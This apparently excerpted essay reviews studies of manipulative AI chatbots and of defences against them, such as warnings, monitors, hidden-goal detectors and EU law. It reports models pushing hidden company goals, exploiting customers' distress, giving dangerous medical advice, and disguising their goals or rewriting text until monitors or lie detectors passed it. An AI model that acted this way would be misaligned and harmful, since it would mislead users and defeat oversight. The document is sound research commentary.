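*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether targeted ads still work on people who know about the targeting. Its three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people, compared political ads that matched the viewer's personality with ads that did not, and some ads came with a pop-up warning about targeting. People found the matched ads more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference.

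Participants judged how persuasive the ads were, so the studies don't show whether anyone changed a vote. But the targeted ads kept their advantage even when a pop-up gave viewers much the same information that women in Lorenz-Spreen's experiments had worked out with the help of their personality scores. Learning that an ad was designed to suit her gives a viewer no particular reason to think it is wrong.

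The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop and the AI labels on policy messages also made no significant difference to what people chose or believed. But Orchinik and Rand's short warning roughly halved attitude change. These experiments differ too much to show which feature makes a warning effective.

### A watchdog beside the chat

A warning may work better if it arrives with the manipulative message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. It then names the suspected tactic and asks the user to reconsider the message.

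Each participant received 28 messages from the chatbot, ten of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. In one, the chatbot warmly described a Paris hotel as "a boutique gem" but gave its cheaper, better-rated rival a single plain sentence. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups had the dog. One of them could dismiss its warnings, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

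| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning, written reply required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the live warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference to how often they followed the chatbot. Half of those with no help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who could dismiss the warning.

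Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message. Those with the dog may have seen no point in flagging a message after it had barked. But when asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, people who had seen the warnings reported no more than anyone else. The warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them more aware of being manipulated.

Noticing a tactic didn't guarantee that people would resist it either. People flagged the chatbot's false claims to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread, more often than any other tactic, but still only 14 per cent of the time. They went along with 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with those claims, almost as many as with flattery.

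Writing a reply was the part of this experiment most like self-examination. The researchers had predicted that it would protect people most, but it wasn't clearly better than a warning people could dismiss. The researchers suggest that writing may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, or that people used their replies to talk themselves into the recommendation, which would be motivated reasoning. The experiment tested neither explanation, and the difference between the two kinds of live warning could be due to chance.

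The dog was often wrong. For people who could dismiss it, it missed 1.27 of the ten scripted manipulations on average and barked at 4.07 other messages. The share of barks that matched the script was therefore

(10 − 1.27) / (10 − 1.27 + 4.07) = 0.68

About a third of the dog's alarms were false, so the dog may simply have made people wary of the chatbot. The main results cover only the choices participants made after manipulation, not those they made after ordinary messages, so they don't show whether people also rejected more good advice. Participants also didn't have to pay for the overpriced hotel.

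### Showing people the hidden objective

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave people much more information. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted the conversation after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure, and users could click to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

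In the ordinary window, people moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with DISARM. With DISARM, they also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0), but their willingness to act on its advice fell less than their trust did. Even with the tags on the screen, 40.5 per cent of people's messages contained no pushback, and only 4.6 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives.

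This effect is much larger than that of the bookshop labels. One possible reason is that DISARM explained what the chatbot was trying to achieve and which words served that purpose, whereas a shopper who saw "Sponsored" had to work that out herself. Another is that people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to report agreeing with it. The bookshop experiment measured which book people took, which is harder to change to please a researcher than a reported opinion. The DISARM experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether tagging one by mistake would turn people against good advice.

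The biggest limitation is that the tags DISARM displayed came from the chatbot itself, which wrote down its chosen tactic and incentive before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier's agreement with human coders was only 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two human coders' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment therefore shows what accurate explanations could do if someone could produce them. AI Watchdog's classifier had an easier task because its chatbot had instructions to use five fairly obvious tactics at set points.

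### Finding a sales goal in the text

Training separate AI systems to spot manipulation is appealing because people are poor at it, and even a simple statistical formula beat the players in the Italian detective game. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such detectors work when given only the conversation.

The researchers first asked each of 15 language models to choose between two options, with no goal in its instructions. In one case, an airline customer could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. They then named the other option as the company's goal in the system prompt. If the model then recommended the voucher more often, the instruction was the cause.

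Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal. Twelve also used a customer's distress or shortage of money as a reason to accept what the company wanted. When the airline customer said money was extremely tight, the model gave this as the reason to take the voucher, which was worth $270 less.

The team trained detectors on replies from models that had a goal but no instruction to hide it. One of the detectors' two main tasks was to tell whether a sales push exploited something the customer had disclosed. The best detector was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with at most 62 per cent for general-purpose chatbots. The detectors' skill at this task carried over to replies from models told to hide their goal.

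The other job was to tell whether a push came from the company's instructions or was the model's own idea, which matters for deciding whom to hold responsible. The researchers scored this by how often a detector would rank a company-driven push above a spontaneous one, so guessing scores 50 per cent:

| Replies tested | Detectors trained on open selling |
|---|---|
| Open goal | 94.9% |
| Hidden goal, same models | 61.2% |
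| Hidden goal, models new to the detector | 53.3% |

The detectors probably failed because they had learned to recognise sales language. When a chatbot pursues its goal openly, its wording contains signs of that goal, and even a method based on counting words could detect many of them. A chatbot instructed to write like a neutral adviser leaves those signs out. The detectors still scored 88 per cent when the chatbot posed as a caring friend, but 48 per cent when it gave only plain facts.

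Hidden goals leave traces of their own, since a detector trained on them scored 95.5 per cent. Training a detector on both open and hidden selling raised its score on unfamiliar models from 53.3 to 84.3 per cent. An auditor therefore needs examples of the disguise a company is using, or of similar disguises.

Even so, Ellie could be hard to catch. A shopper who asks about headphones for long flights may not mention any distress or money worries to exploit. A comparison that sounds neutral can also still favour the sponsored pair, much as flat descriptions of the alternatives did in the bookshop.

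False alarms would also be a problem. On a set of replies in which 9.1 per cent were exploitative, the best detector caught 67 per cent of these and was right in 65 per cent of its alarms. That means it wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of the other replies. If only 1 per cent of a chatbot's replies were exploitative, the share of correct alarms would be

(0.01 × 0.67) / (0.01 × 0.67 + 0.99 × 0.036) = 0.16

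or about one in six. A regulator with staff to read the flagged conversations could work with that, but a shopper might soon start ignoring the alarms.

### Context and transparency

Tarsney proposes two safeguards that don't require proving what a machine or its owner intended. One is "defensive systems" that add context to AI-generated statements. If Ellie mentioned that the sponsored headphones had won a comfort award, a defensive system could add that a competitor had won a more respected one. Such a note can be useful even if the omission was innocent, and unlike a bare warning, it gives the shopper information to weigh.

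The other safeguard is "extreme transparency" about how AI-generated content was produced. If this covered system prompts, a reviewer could read the retailer's instruction to put sponsored headphones first. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that platforms could require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals. An auditor could then look up the goal instead of inferring it from the chatbot's wording.

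Companies would object to publishing their prompts, calling them trade secrets. The more basic problem is that a prompt contains only the goals somebody wrote down. The GPT-4o update that flattered users did so because of its training, so publishing its prompt would not have exposed the cause.

### Who checks the checker?

Any system that comments on a chatbot's answers can also influence the user. For example, a retailer that supplied both Ellie and the dog could train the dog to bark only at praise for rival headphones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their own tool as a second layer of persuasion on top of the first, and they think independent audits of such monitors should be a minimum requirement.

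A monitor also reads the user's entire conversation with the AI. In the Watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more followed its steering more often and reported less manipulation. A company that collected such conversations could learn which customers are easiest to steer, so the researchers want future versions of the monitor to run on the user's own device.

A second monitor helps only if it catches messages that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of manipulative messages, both will miss only 4 per cent if their failures are unrelated, but may miss the full 20 per cent if they share a blind spot. Shared blind spots are a real risk. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues had trained on open selling failed when the goal was hidden, and two general-purpose chatbots did slightly worse than guessing on the same kind of reply. A manipulator might also revise its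 messages until they passed a monitor, much as Llama 3.3 rewrote false stories until a lie detector accepted them.

Their method could be used to test monitors, because the researchers set the goals themselves and so know which replies a monitor should catch. An independent body could keep a changing set of such conversations, including honest ones, and publish how often each monitor misses manipulation and how often it raises a false alarm. It would have to keep the conversations secret, or developers could train their monitors to pass the test.

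### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban covers marketing or using AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and cause harm or are reasonably likely to.

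A regulator does not have to show that anyone aimed to distort people's behaviour, because the effect is enough. This avoids part of the dispute about intent. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the harm must be significant. Buying a disappointing pair of headphones is unlikely to meet that test. A stronger case would be a reply in tests by Jiang and colleagues, where Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, following a company goal, advised an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home rather than go to hospital.

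Separate rules on disclosure took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Businesses must disclose deepfakes and label public AI-generated text that no human has reviewed, Tridwip (2026) reports in *EU introduces world's first AI law*.

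Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), so the duty now covers them too. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

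A notice that Ellie is an AI would not mention the commission. Advertising laws may require the retailer to disclose it, but a regulator would have to find out about the commission before enforcing them.

### What the user still has to notice

Honesty with oneself takes a lot of attention. A user has to notice a wish, or a gap in her knowledge, usually with nothing on the screen to prompt her. After a briefing, she still has to recognise the tactic when the chatbot uses it. With a live monitor, she only has to see the alert, and the Watchdog results suggest that the alert can change her choice even if she never consciously concludes that the chatbot is manipulating her.

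A customer doesn't need to notice manipulation if the model won't pursue the company's hidden goal. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model that did not follow the company's goal. It pushed the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies under any instruction, while Google's Gemini models did so in 86 to 91 per cent when the goal was open. Developers can evidently do a lot to protect customers before they type anything. But a customer can't tell which kind of model a shop is using, so she depends on somebody else to test it.

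A monitor and a user also have different information. The monitor can compare an answer with thousands of others, but it has no record of what the user hopes to hear unless she has typed it. The doctoral student might never mention her missing chapters to the chatbot. A monitor could then find nothing wrong with the chatbot's praise for her plan, even though she has good reason to doubt it.

Monitors may also make people less careful. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. A monitor's silence could also reassure people, but how much it should depends on how often the monitor misses manipulation. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are misleading, and a monitor stays silent on 95 per cent of honest answers and 20 per cent of misleading ones. The chance that an unflagged answer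 is misleading then falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the retailer can disguise misleading answers so that 90 per cent of them get past the monitor, the chance falls only to 4.7 per cent. Users can't tell these cases apart from the screen, so they need to know how well the monitor performs against hidden goals before they treat silence as a reason to stop checking.
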